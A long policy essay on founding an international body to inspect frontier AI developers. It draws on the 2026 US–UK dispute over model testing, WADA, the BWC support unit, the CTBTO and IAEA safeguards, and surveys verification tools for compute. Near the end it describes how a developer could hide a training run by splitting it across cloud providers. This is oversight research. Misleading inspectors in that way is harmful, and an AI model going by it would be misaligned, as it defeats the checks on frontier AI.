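Within three weeks, on 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on 12 October that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models. The only one he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, whereas the press reports of the request had mentioned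 OpenAI and Anthropic. His statement confirms that Britain has access to some new models, but it doesn't show that the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

The institute's letter and the minister's speech are public. The White House request, the reason for it and its withdrawal are known from press reports, some of which rely on unnamed officials. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. The reports agree, and the British official's confirmation makes it hard to doubt that Washington made the request. But nobody outside the two governments can say exactly what it covered.

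Even on the most cautious reading, Washington could interrupt Britain's testing with almost no effort, without a new law or even an order. The American official described a delay rather than a ban, but pre-release tests lose much of their value if they are delayed until after release.

Washington did change its mind, which suggests that middle powers can have some influence. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, and Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, as NDTV Profit reports. But Britain is one of America's closest allies, and its institute is useful to the companies. A body representing thirty countries, some of them on poor terms with Washington, would find it harder to win back access this way. A binding order like the one of 12 June would also be harder to undo than an informal request.

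### What middle powers could do alone

Middle powers' strongest tool is access to their markets. The European Union already uses it. Other countries could pass a common law barring companies from selling a frontier model in any of them until the new body has inspected it. A company might give up the Norwegian market to avoid inspection, but it would be less willing to give up Europe, Canada and Japan together.

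A ban would also hurt the countries that imposed it. After the June order, Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reported that a member of the House of Lords had asked whether reliance on American companies in health, education and security was now a critical weakness. A government that relies on American products in those areas can't easily threaten to ban them. Washington could retaliate too. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies.

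American export law creates a more basic difficulty. If a group of middle powers required Anthropic to show a model to an international team, and the US government forbade showing it to any foreigner, the company couldn't obey both. In June it obeyed the US government and lost all its customers for the affected models, so it would probably obey again and leave the middle powers' smaller market.

Data centres on its own soil give a country more direct leverage. A government can send inspectors into a building on its territory without a treaty, and it can make inspection a condition of planning permission or a grid connection. Inspectors could count chips, measure electricity use and demand to know who rents the machines. They would learn much less about what the machines were doing, because the company controls the records and software that would show this. A company could also keep its riskiest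 tests at home and use foreign data centres only to serve customers.

A state also gains leverage over a developer by hosting its offices. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could give inspectors a right to enter the building and question staff. This gives Britain more leverage over a frontier developer than any other middle power has, though it is incomplete because Google is an American company and could move people or computers out of Britain's reach.

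In theory, chip supply is a stronger tool than either. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, South Korea supplies most of the fast memory they need, and Japan provides essential equipment and materials. A British minister told the House of Lords that her government wanted to "bring to the table technologies that no one else can do without", and these countries already have such technologies.

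Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands would find it very hard to pressure the United States by threatening to cut off chips and chipmaking equipment. ASML's machines contain American parts, and Washington claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology. All four also depend on the United States for their defence. Even if they all cut off supplies, the chips already installed would keep working for years. They have little left to withhold from China, since the Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell it the most advanced machines. The threat could work against a smaller country that wanted to build frontier AI outside the inspection system, but such a country is not the main problem at present.

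Money and expertise are easier to use because nobody else has to agree. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American institute's budget at about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British one. A group of middle powers could build a larger testing organisation than any that exists now, and it could test any model with published weights without permission. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) observes that open models such as China's DeepSeek and Qwen keep improving on benchmarks. Middle-power testers could therefore examine some leading Chinese models more closely than the American ones, though only after release and without seeing how the company had tested them.

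Middle powers can also set the agenda. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN that Britain could be an "honest broker" in drawing up one set of global standards for frontier AI, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. He wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* lists independent verification among his principles. If Washington or Beijing accepted that principle, it would matter more than thirty more signatures from countries without frontier companies, but American agreement is unlikely because Trump opposes global regulation.

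In the longer run, some middle powers want to stop depending on other states for AI. The proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to ensure that Europe's access to important AI doesn't depend on another state's goodwill. If Europe had its own frontier companies, it would become a developer state with something to offer in return for inspections elsewhere. Building those companies would take years, and they would need inspecting too.

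### Whose sponsorship is indispensable

The body does not need funding from a great power. The Sinai force needed American money at the start because it had to build camps and roads in a desert. An AI body would spend mainly on engineers' time and computing power, and if the Associated Press figures are right, Britain alone already spends about $80 million a year on such work. Twenty governments could afford several times that. American and Chinese contributions would still be welcome, chiefly because governments tend to give more attention to an organisation they help to fund.

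The headquarters should probably be in neither the United States nor China. The host state decides who gets a visa, and inspectors from a rival state would have reason to worry about surveillance. The host doesn't need to be a great power. Austria has hosted the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Italy has hosted the headquarters of the Multinational Force and Observers in Sinai. A middle power can be a better host than the United States or China, provided that both trust it enough to send their nationals there.

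Political defence is harder to assign. The International Criminal Court has many supporters, but the strongest states, the United States, China and Russia, have never joined. In September The Hague Insider reported that Washington was preparing what could be its most sweeping sanctions yet against the court. The court still works, so middle powers can keep an institution alive despite American hostility. But its staff suffer heavily, and an AI inspectorate would have to recruit engineers who could easily work elsewhere. It needs at least one sponsor that neither the United States nor China could punish without serious harm to itself. Apart from those two, the only plausible candidate is the European Union, which would have to be willing to use its trade power on the body's behalf.

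Only the states where AI developers are based can give the body full power over the companies it inspects. Middle powers can examine what companies sell to them, publish openly or run on their territory. But to examine a developer's own tests, where the incidents of 2026 began, inspectors need the cooperation of the government whose laws bind the company. The body therefore needs the United States as a sponsor to inspect American laboratories, and China to inspect Chinese ones. Without them, middle powers can found a good testing and standards organisation, but not an inspectorate for frontier AI.

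Whether the United States and China must both join at the beginning is less clear. The nuclear agency's drafters started with the states that were willing and left membership open to the Soviet Union, which then joined. But they were not asking any state to open a weapons plant, whereas American AI companies would resist foreign inspectors if their Chinese competitors had none. The three-out-of-five rule wouldn't solve this either. A similar list for AI might include Britain, Canada and France, and those three could bring the treaty into force without the United States or China, the two countries that matter most.

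A better rule would set separate conditions for opening the organisation and for requiring companies to admit its inspectors. The secretariat could open once enough middle powers had ratified, and they would fund it and host it in one of their capitals. American and Chinese companies would have to admit inspectors only after both governments had ratified, starting on the same day. Neither country would then have to go first, and the other states could prepare without the approval of either.

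## Whether to found a new organisation or use an existing one

The inspection body's secretariat needs a legal form to rent offices, hire engineers and store companies' secrets, even if it opens before the United States and China have ratified anything. Its founders could write a treaty that creates a separate organisation, as the founders of the International Atomic Energy Agency did. They could also set the body up inside the UN, attach a few staff to an existing secretariat, add a department to an existing agency, or register a foundation in a country such as Switzerland.

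The choice affects who can close the body and whether a company can sue its inspectors. Most international organisations are immune from lawsuits in local courts and searches by local police, and their staff usually have immunity for their official work. An AI inspectorate would need this protection more than most, because its files would hold trade secrets. Without it, a company that disliked a finding could sue the engineer who signed the report, or ask a court to make the inspectorate hand over a competitor's file.

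| Form | Who creates it | Who can close it | Who appoints the head | Where immunity comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation linked to the UN | States that ratify the treaty | The members together | The members, through a board or conference | The treaty and an agreement with the seat state |
| UN subsidiary organ | The General Assembly or Security Council | The organ that created it | Usually the Secretary-General | A 1946 convention on the UN's immunities |
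| Unit in an existing secretariat | Members of a treaty, with the host's consent | The same members, if they don't renew it | The host organisation | The host's existing agreements |
| Department of an existing agency | The agency's member states | The same member states | The agency's director | The agency's existing agreements |
| Foundation under national law | A founder who signs a deed and provides capital | The national authority that supervises foundations, or a court | The foundation's board | The seat state, if it chooses to grant any |

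### What each form gives and costs

Only a treaty can commit states in advance to admitting inspectors. A treaty organisation also has its own members and budget, so a single government can leave it but can't close it. Any link it has to the UN is an agreement between two independent organisations. The IAEA, for example, reports to the General Assembly every year and can take matters to the Security Council, but its director doesn't work for the UN Secretary-General. The peacekeeping force in Sinai operates without any such link.

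The state that hosts the headquarters grants inspectors immunity in a headquarters agreement, but only on its own territory. An inspector with an office in Geneva would do much of her work in California, where Swiss immunity would not apply. A treaty can require every member to grant immunity, including the states under inspection, but it can take many years. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate and another four years to come into force.

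The UN can create a subsidiary organ with a single vote. The Security Council can order a state to admit the organ's inspectors, as it did with the commissions that searched Iraq for banned weapons. But the United States and China can each veto such a decision, so the Council can't impose inspectors on either of them.

No state can veto a General Assembly resolution. In December 2016, after Russia had repeatedly blocked Security Council action on Syria, the Assembly voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to set up an office to collect evidence of crimes in the Syrian war. The Secretary-General appointed its head the following summer. But the Assembly could not order Syria to let the investigators in, and they worked from abroad until the government fell in December 2024. An AI organ that the Assembly created over American objections would probably be unable to make the United States admit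 its inspectors. Its staff would at least have legal immunity in California from the first day, because the United States joined the 1946 convention on UN privileges and immunities in 1970.

A UN organ would also share the UN's financial problems. The Assembly's $3.45 billion budget for 2026 largely follows a proposal to cut resources by 15 per cent and staff by nearly 19 per cent, according to the United Nations. By the end of 2025, members owed a record $1.57 billion in unpaid dues to the regular budget. The UN must also credit unspent money back to its members, even money it could not spend because they paid late or not at all, as the United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026) explains. Gabriel Accascina's proposed UN evaluation unit would be cheap to start because it relies on assets the UN already owns, but it would compete for staff in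 an organisation that is cutting posts.

Members of an existing agency can give it a new task without a new treaty. The chemical weapons organisation at first investigated only whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria, not who had used them. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let the secretariat identify those responsible, and the director general formed a team to do it. The team had offices, immunities and experienced colleagues from the start. Russia argued that the new task went beyond the treaty and has rejected the team's findings.

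An AI department would fit much less easily within the IAEA, whose statute is about atomic energy. Amending the statute is slow. The IAEA's members approved an amendment to enlarge the board in 1999, but too few have ratified it for it to take effect. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for telecommunications, has a more suitable subject and admits companies as members alongside states. But it mainly sets technical standards and allocates radio frequencies, and it has no inspectorate to build on.

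### The support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without any organisation to run it. In 2001 the United States rejected the plan for a verification system, and in 2006 the members agreed to fund something much smaller, a three-person Implementation Support Unit inside the UN's disarmament office in Geneva. The unit now has four posts and serves a treaty with nearly 190 members.

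The unit organises meetings and puts states that need help in touch with states that offer it. It also collects the declarations that members have promised to file every year on subjects such as high-security laboratories, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. Fewer than half of the members filed one when the unit began, and somewhat more than half do now. The unit's reminders and help with the forms probably contributed to the increase, though other governments were also pressing states to file. The unit passes the declarations on to the members but has no mandate to check whether they are true.

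This limit mattered in 2022, when Russia accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The members held a formal consultation in Geneva, which the unit helped to organise, but reached no agreement. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. Only Russia and China voted for it, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten Council members abstained. Most governments did not believe the accusation but had no neutral inspectors who could visit the laboratories and refute it.

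The unit's future is also insecure. Its mandate lasts only until the next review conference, which is due by 2027 and works by consensus, so a single state could block its renewal. The members fund the unit, so late payments disrupt it too. By 2018 unpaid dues threatened the convention's meetings, and the members created a reserve fund.

A similar unit for AI could open within about a year, and almost nobody would object to it. It could run the register of containment failures that the scientists asked for in October, and publish which countries had filed reports. But the founders should not count on it to grow. The biological weapons unit has added one post in twenty years. Governments had already rejected inspectors for that treaty, so the unit's small size is not why it has none. But a small unit does let governments say they have acted.

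### The anti-doping agency

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) is the best-known example of a body that governments run together with the industry it oversees. After a doping scandal at the 1998 Tour de France, the International Olympic Committee (IOC) called a conference in Lausanne and offered to lead a new agency. Several governments objected that the IOC should not control an agency whose findings might damage the reputation of the Games, from which the IOC earns its money.

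The compromise, reached in November 1999, was a foundation under Swiss law, with its legal seat in Lausanne and its main office in Montreal. Governments and the Olympic movement hold equal numbers of seats on its board. The IOC paid for the first two years, and since then each side has paid half of the core budget.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) is a foundation with no power over states, so it gets its authority from contracts. Its code, which a world conference approved in 2003, defines doping and sets rules for testers. Sports federations sign the code, athletes accept it when they compete, and the Olympic Charter requires every Olympic sport to apply it. Governments could not formally bind themselves to a private code, so in 2005 they wrote a UNESCO treaty that commits them to the code's principles. The treaty came into force in 2007, in WADA's eighth year.

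An AI foundation could begin the same way. Developers would sign contracts that admit its inspectors, and a treaty could follow. But nobody has the kind of power over an AI company that the IOC has over a sport, which it can exclude from the Olympics. Large customers and insurers come closest to having it.

WADA's early handling of the Russian doping scandal shows how a narrow mandate can stop a body from acting. From 2010 Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for Russia's national anti-doping agency, told WADA about systematic doping there. WADA officials believed him but thought they had no power to investigate. One of them eventually put him in touch with a journalist at the German broadcaster ARD, whose film came out in December 2014. WADA then appointed a commission, which confirmed much of the story within a year. A revised code also gave WADA explicit investigative powers.

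The conflict of interest became obvious in July 2016, when WADA recommended that the IOC consider barring all Russian competitors from the Games in Rio. The IOC left the decision to each sport's federation, and more than 200 Russians competed. WADA's president at the time, Craig Reedie, was also a vice-president of the IOC. Even if he acted in good faith, this was a problem because he held senior posts in both the organisation that gave the advice and the one that declined it. WADA later required its president to be independent of both sport and government.

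Governments have conflicts of interest too. In 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for a banned heart drug. China's anti-doping agency blamed contamination in a hotel kitchen, and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) did not appeal. When the case became public in 2024, American officials accused WADA of favouring China. A Swiss prosecutor hired by WADA found no favouritism, but this did little to satisfy the critics. The United States withheld $3.6 million in dues, so it lost its place on WADA's executive committee.

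A board divided equally between companies and governments would be riskier in AI than in sport. The sporting half of WADA's board represents dozens of federations, few of which have a stake in any one case. There are only five to ten frontier AI developers, so almost every case would concern a board member or its direct competitor. Founders could copy WADA's contracts without giving companies seats on the board.

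Founders who chose a foundation would also have to negotiate immunity separately. Gavi, a vaccine fund that is also a Swiss foundation, obtained immunities from Switzerland in 2009, but they apply only there. An AI foundation would face American courts much as any other charity does, and a developer would be most likely to sue there.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN already has two AI bodies. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a panel of 40 scientists and other experts, and a Global Dialogue in which governments and others discuss AI policy, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

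The consensus lasted less than six months. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States demanded a vote and lost it by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. AP (2026) quoted an American diplomat as saying her country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies that may be influenced by authoritarian regimes". America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China. Ukraine abstained because one of the experts was Russian.

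The Secretary-General chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by two UN agencies and the UN's technology office. Two members are American and two are Chinese. Their terms run until February 2029, and their main product is an annual report that analyses existing research, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). They don't test models and have no right to demand them from companies.

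The panel could still help an inspectorate by giving governments a shared account of which abilities are dangerous. Governments need this before they can agree on thresholds. But turning the panel into the inspectorate would be a mistake. Governments accept scientists from rival countries on the panel because its reports contain no accusations, and they would fight much harder over each seat if the members could find a company in breach.

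In November 2026 Russia asked the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, to endorse a resolution on both bodies. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the 13-paragraph draft. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik, says the draft opposes a monopoly on AI by a few countries and companies, calls for wider access for developing countries and leaves out military uses.

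The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions, while Russian media report 42. EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for a trade resolution at the same meeting, so one of its two figures may be a copying error. But 47 is plausible for the AI draft, because it would bring the total to 183 countries, about as many as took part in the trade vote. On either count, more countries abstained or voted against the draft than supported it. The full Assembly will consider the draft in December.

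A TASS report names Brazil, India and China among the supporters. Mexico also voted in favour, but asked that the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies be respected. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies, and Britain pointed to the lack of consensus. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the text was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before that process had properly begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part in the second Global Dialogue.

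This vote does not show where governments stand on international oversight, because most of the Western governments that opposed the draft had voted for the panel nine months earlier, and some were surely reluctant to support any AI text from Russia. A proposal from Finland or Barbados would divide the Assembly differently.

The UN route could become hard. Under the UN Charter, decisions on the budget need a two-thirds majority of those voting, and abstentions don't count. Russia's draft got 58 per cent. If the Assembly split the same way over money for an AI inspectorate, twelve opponents would have to change sides for it to pass.

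### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, at a conference in Shanghai, and the Chinese government offered that city as the headquarters. The proposal was mainly about sharing AI technology, helping developing countries catch up and coordinating national rules. It did not include inspectors, and it left the membership and charter to talks with interested countries.

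Such an organisation would appeal to many of the states that voted for Russia's draft. At the Security Council in September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony", according to the Russian site CNews.

A headquarters in Shanghai would make the organisation a poor home for an inspectorate, for the same reasons that count against Washington. China would also probably have a strong say in choosing the director. The organisation could be more useful for getting Chinese laboratories to report under common rules, because China might accept rules it had helped write in Shanghai more readily than the same rules from a network of American allies. Inspectors from a separate body could then check the reports, as the IAEA does alongside the joint inspectorate of Argentina and Brazil.

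### One central body or many

The governance of AI is already spread across a Chinese organisation, two UN bodies, a network of institutes and the Paris declaration. Scholars disagree about how much this matters. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp set out the arguments in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), drawing on the history of trade, environmental and security agreements. A central body has more political weight and spares governments the cost of attending many meetings on the same subject, which poorer countries can't afford. But it is slow to create and hard to change. It also has to choose between strict rules that few states accept and weak rules that nearly all accept.

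States negotiated the 1997 landmine ban outside the existing forum. Talks in Geneva had produced only modest limits because they required consensus, so Canada invited willing states to Ottawa, and 122 of them signed a complete ban about fourteen months later. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. The ban still succeeded, because it removed mines from many countries and put pressure on others, but an AI inspectorate without those three countries would have almost no frontier companies to inspect.

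Canada was forum shopping, which means taking an issue to whichever institution is likely to give the answer a government wants. Rich countries did the same in the 1980s when they moved talks on patents and copyright from the UN's intellectual property agency to trade negotiations, where they could use access to their markets as a bargaining chip. Cihon and his co-authors accept that forum shopping can help states get around a blocked forum. It does more harm in inspection, because if two bodies can both certify a model, a developer will go to the more lenient one, and the stricter body will lose business until it relaxes its tests.

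The risk of capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator, is an argument both for and against a central body. Companies can concentrate their lobbying on a central body and gain a great deal if they succeed. Yet a small evaluator that depends on one developer for access is easier to influence than an agency with many member states. A second inspectorate is useful because it might notice that the first has become lenient, provided the two don't compete for the same clients.

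In *Global AI governance* (2024), Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi doubt that governments could agree on a strong central body, because the great powers see AI as central to their competition. They argue for strengthening existing institutions and the links between them. Events since then mostly support them. The initiatives that governments agreed on in autumn 2026 were all voluntary, and no great power yet backs a central inspectorate. But better links between existing institutions would not create a right of inspection that binds the United States and China.

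Cihon, Maas and Kemp warn that locking in a badly designed central institution could be worse than fragmentation. The danger is especially great in AI, where a treaty might define frontier models by a measure that means little by the time the treaty comes into force. Founders can reduce the risk by putting technical details in an annex that members can change without a new round of ratification. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals it controls in such an annex. Even so, Novichok nerve agents did not appear on the list until June 2020, more than two years after the Salisbury poisoning of March 2018. An AI body would need to let its board or chief scientist revise the tests within weeks.

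The case for centralisation is therefore strongest for inspections. Each additional inspectorate with access to a model's weights is another place from which the weights could leak, and each would interrupt the company again. Test methods, however, benefit from variety, because a second institute may find what the first missed. A treaty organisation is probably the best form for the inspectorate, since it can oblige the United States and China to admit inspectors and protect them from lawsuits. The institutes could keep developing methods separately, and the inspectorate could adopt those that work.

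## Whether the body can be built before the treaty and the methods exist

A treaty organisation would take years to negotiate, and its inspectors would need mostly untested methods to check AI companies. People who want inspections disagree about which problem to solve first.

Some think rules and methods must come before inspectors. An inspector can't find a company in breach of a rule that nobody has agreed to, and a new body that raised a false alarm with an unproven test might never recover its reputation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns governments not to pass rules that depend on hardware still in research, since nobody could enforce them and regulators would lose credibility, and recommends that governments fund the research instead.

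Others reply that there will never be rules unless somebody builds the means of checking them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that states may be much readier to agree on rules they can reliably verify. A preparatory body could develop and test the methods while diplomats negotiate, and it would have trained staff when a treaty took effect. Ansari accepts part of this argument and wants states to start coordinating now on registers of AI chips and on identity checks for customers who rent large amounts of computing power.

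The disagreement depends partly on what counts as having a treaty, because a treaty can take years to enter into force after states sign it. The body that prepares for the nuclear-test-ban treaty opened after states had signed it, and thirty years later the treaty is still not in force.

### Thirty years of preparing for a test ban

Scientists worked on detecting nuclear tests long before diplomats wrote the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. From 1976 a group of government experts in Geneva designed a worldwide exchange of data from earthquake stations, and it ran large trials in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. The treaty's negotiators could therefore list monitoring stations in its text.

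The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. On 19 November the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission, and its secretariat started work in Vienna the following March, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). (CTBTO is the organisation that the treaty will create, and the commission uses the name in the meantime.)

The commission could open without waiting for ratifications, but the treaty still lacks nine of the 44 it needs to enter into force. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 (AP, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning to US and Russia*, 2026). Support is still broad, with 188 signatures and 179 ratifications by August 2026 (Gungor, *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test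 ban*, 2026).

The commission's main achievement is a network that detects explosions. Seismic stations pick up shock waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations very low-pitched sound in the air. Other stations collect radioactive particles and gases. They all send their data to Vienna, where analysts locate each event and pass the results to the member states. The treaty calls for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025 the commission had certified 293 of the stations and 14 of the laboratories, but it had not started work on 13 stations.

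This takes a fairly large organisation. The CTBTO has 340 staff from 92 countries and a 2025 budget of $139 million, according to its *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

The network was already useful when it was far from complete. It has detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea has announced. For the first, in 2006, analysts had detections from 22 stations and could narrow the site to 880 square kilometres. For the sixth, in 2017, they had detections from 189 stations and narrowed it to 109 square kilometres, partly because the explosion was much bigger.

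But the CTBTO's network can't always tell what caused a tremor. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. American officials put the event's magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China denied the charge, as Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports. CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can identify a nuclear explosion.

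In such cases, the treaty allows an on-site inspection, in which a team searches the suspected area for physical evidence such as radioactive gas. No state can request one until the treaty is in force, so the accusation against China remains unresolved.

In the meantime, the inspectors practise. In November 2026, about 250 experts gathered in the Namibian desert for a mock inspection with about 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026). It was the third exercise on this scale, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. The commission's head, Robert Floyd, told Kommersant that the organisers planted evidence for one team to find, while other participants played the inspected state and the states that had asked for the inspection.

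About 240 people have completed or joined the commission's inspector training, but the manual for real inspections is still a draft after nearly three decades. A preparatory body can train inspectors and buy their equipment, but while no real inspection is possible, governments have little reason to settle exactly what inspectors may do.

The great powers have taken part more than their ratification records suggest. Russia still runs the 32 monitoring facilities on its territory, the last of which was certified after it revoked its ratification. In 2025 the commission certified a new Chinese station, and Chinese experts helped with a field test of inspection methods in Slovakia. The United States contributes software. States that won't yet accept inspectors may therefore still share measurements. They give up little by sharing seismic data, which reveals hardly anything secret about the country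 and also helps with tsunami warnings, but instruments inside an AI data centre would reveal far more.

The commission also hasn't brought the treaty into force. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and fewer than a dozen since, but the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had all stopped testing by 1992, so the network can't account for all of the decline.

An AI body would also have less guidance than the test-ban commission, whose signatories had a finished text in 1996 that defined the ban, listed the stations and described the inspections. The commission is good evidence that a body can work before its treaty takes effect, but weaker evidence for opening one before states have agreed what it should check. The early history of nuclear inspections is more helpful on that point.

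### How nuclear safeguards grew

The IAEA opened in 1957 without detailed rules for inspections. Its first case came in 1959, when Japan bought three tonnes of uranium through the agency for a research reactor. The board adopted its first general rules in 1961, and they covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat.

Sales of nuclear power stations prompted the next expansion, because companies were soon offering reactors much larger than the rules covered. In 1963 the Soviet Union dropped its opposition to inspections, and between 1964 and 1968 the board extended the rules to large reactors and then to plants that make or reprocess fuel. Inspectors still checked only the plants and materials named in an agreement, so a country could legally run an uninspected plant next to an inspected one.

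France tested a nuclear bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and governments feared that many more countries would follow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, therefore required members without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under inspection. A committee of IAEA members wrote a model agreement for these inspections in less than a year, and the IAEA's board approved it in 1971.

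Under the model agreement, a state counts its nuclear material and reports the total. Inspectors check the count, then use seals and cameras to confirm that nothing has moved between visits. The agency later set thresholds for how much missing material should cause alarm. The threshold for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a first bomb. West Germany and Japan worried about costs and industrial secrets, so the agreement limited routine inspections to agreed points in declared plants.

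India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied without IAEA inspections. The main response was stricter export rules among supplier countries, and the model agreement did not change.

Its weakness became obvious in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council uncovered a large secret weapons programme. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a site where IAEA inspectors had regularly checked the declared buildings but not the others. A year later, samples from North Korea suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

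An AI body could copy how the IAEA then expanded its inspections. From 1993 the IAEA tested new measures, such as wiping surfaces to collect microscopic traces of nuclear material, in countries that volunteered. In 1995 the secretariat worked out which measures the agency's existing agreements allowed and began introducing them. The rest needed new legal powers and became the Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997. States that accept the protocol must report much more, including some research that involves no nuclear material, and must admit inspectors to more places at short notice.

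So the agency opened with thin rules and acquired better ones over forty years. This is encouraging for people who want to start early, but a preparatory AI body would lack one of the agency's advantages. Iraq and North Korea had already accepted inspections by treaty, which gave the IAEA a legal basis for demanding answers and a board that could extend its powers. The AI incidents of 2026 were a comparable shock, but there was no agency to strengthen. If another shock comes, a small body with tested methods could at least tell governments which new powers would have helped.

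### What inspectors could measure now

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, estimates what states could verify immediately and what they could verify after five years of serious effort. States could already check an agreement to pool resources for a common project. They can't yet check rules about what a data centre computes, but five years of work would probably make that possible. The report rates an agreement on detecting AI emergencies only as a "maybe" after five years, and detailed rules on AI weapons would remain very hard to verify.

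These estimates rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Harack and colleagues assume, for example, that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of computing power can achieve.

Ansari rates 20 hardware measures, using literature published up to early 2026, and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are generally the least developed. Physical inspection is the important exception, because a team already has the technical means to walk through a data centre and count chips, although it can't do so continuously.

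The table sorts the main tools by readiness. The tools in the second column are used for other purposes, such as billing customers or enforcing export rules, but not for international inspection of AI.

| What inspectors would check | In use | Prototype or partial version | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Electricity meters, cloud billing records, customs data, satellite images | Software that recognises AI training, checks on a chip's location | Chips that count their own operations or stop without a licence |
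| Training records | Developers' own reports of the computing power they used | Repeating parts of a training run from saved copies | Chips that log training automatically, a neutral data centre to check the logs |
| Models | Tests by national institutes and private evaluators | Tests in a protected area of a chip that hides the model from outsiders | Proof of what a model did across thousands of chips |

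Electricity use is the simplest thing to measure. A large training run draws a lot of power for a long time, and the heat it gives off may be visible from above. But climate simulations and other heavy computing look much the same on a meter. Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based check would raise a false alarm.

Software can narrow down what a data centre is running by monitoring how its chips and network behave. In one set of tests it recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but on the assumption that the data centre was cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested such software against a company that disguises its work.

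A company could also hide a training run by splitting it up. Ansari cites an analysis of BLOOM, an open language model whose training took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations. In theory, its developers could have divided the training into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each, perhaps using several cloud providers, so that each provider would have seen only what looked like an ordinary customer.

Inspectors may soon be able to check where a chip is. A server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip can't be far from the server. A few dozen servers could cover the world, and by one estimate, setting them up and running them for several years would cost less than $1 million.

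Chips that count their own operations are much further off. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner might tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, and another four years to get enough into use. If work began now, inspectors could start relying on such chips sometime between about 2032 and 2034. By then governments may have less power to require them, because that power depends on a handful of manufacturers making nearly all advanced chips. Ansari thinks this concentration could end by about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or 2036 on an optimistic one.

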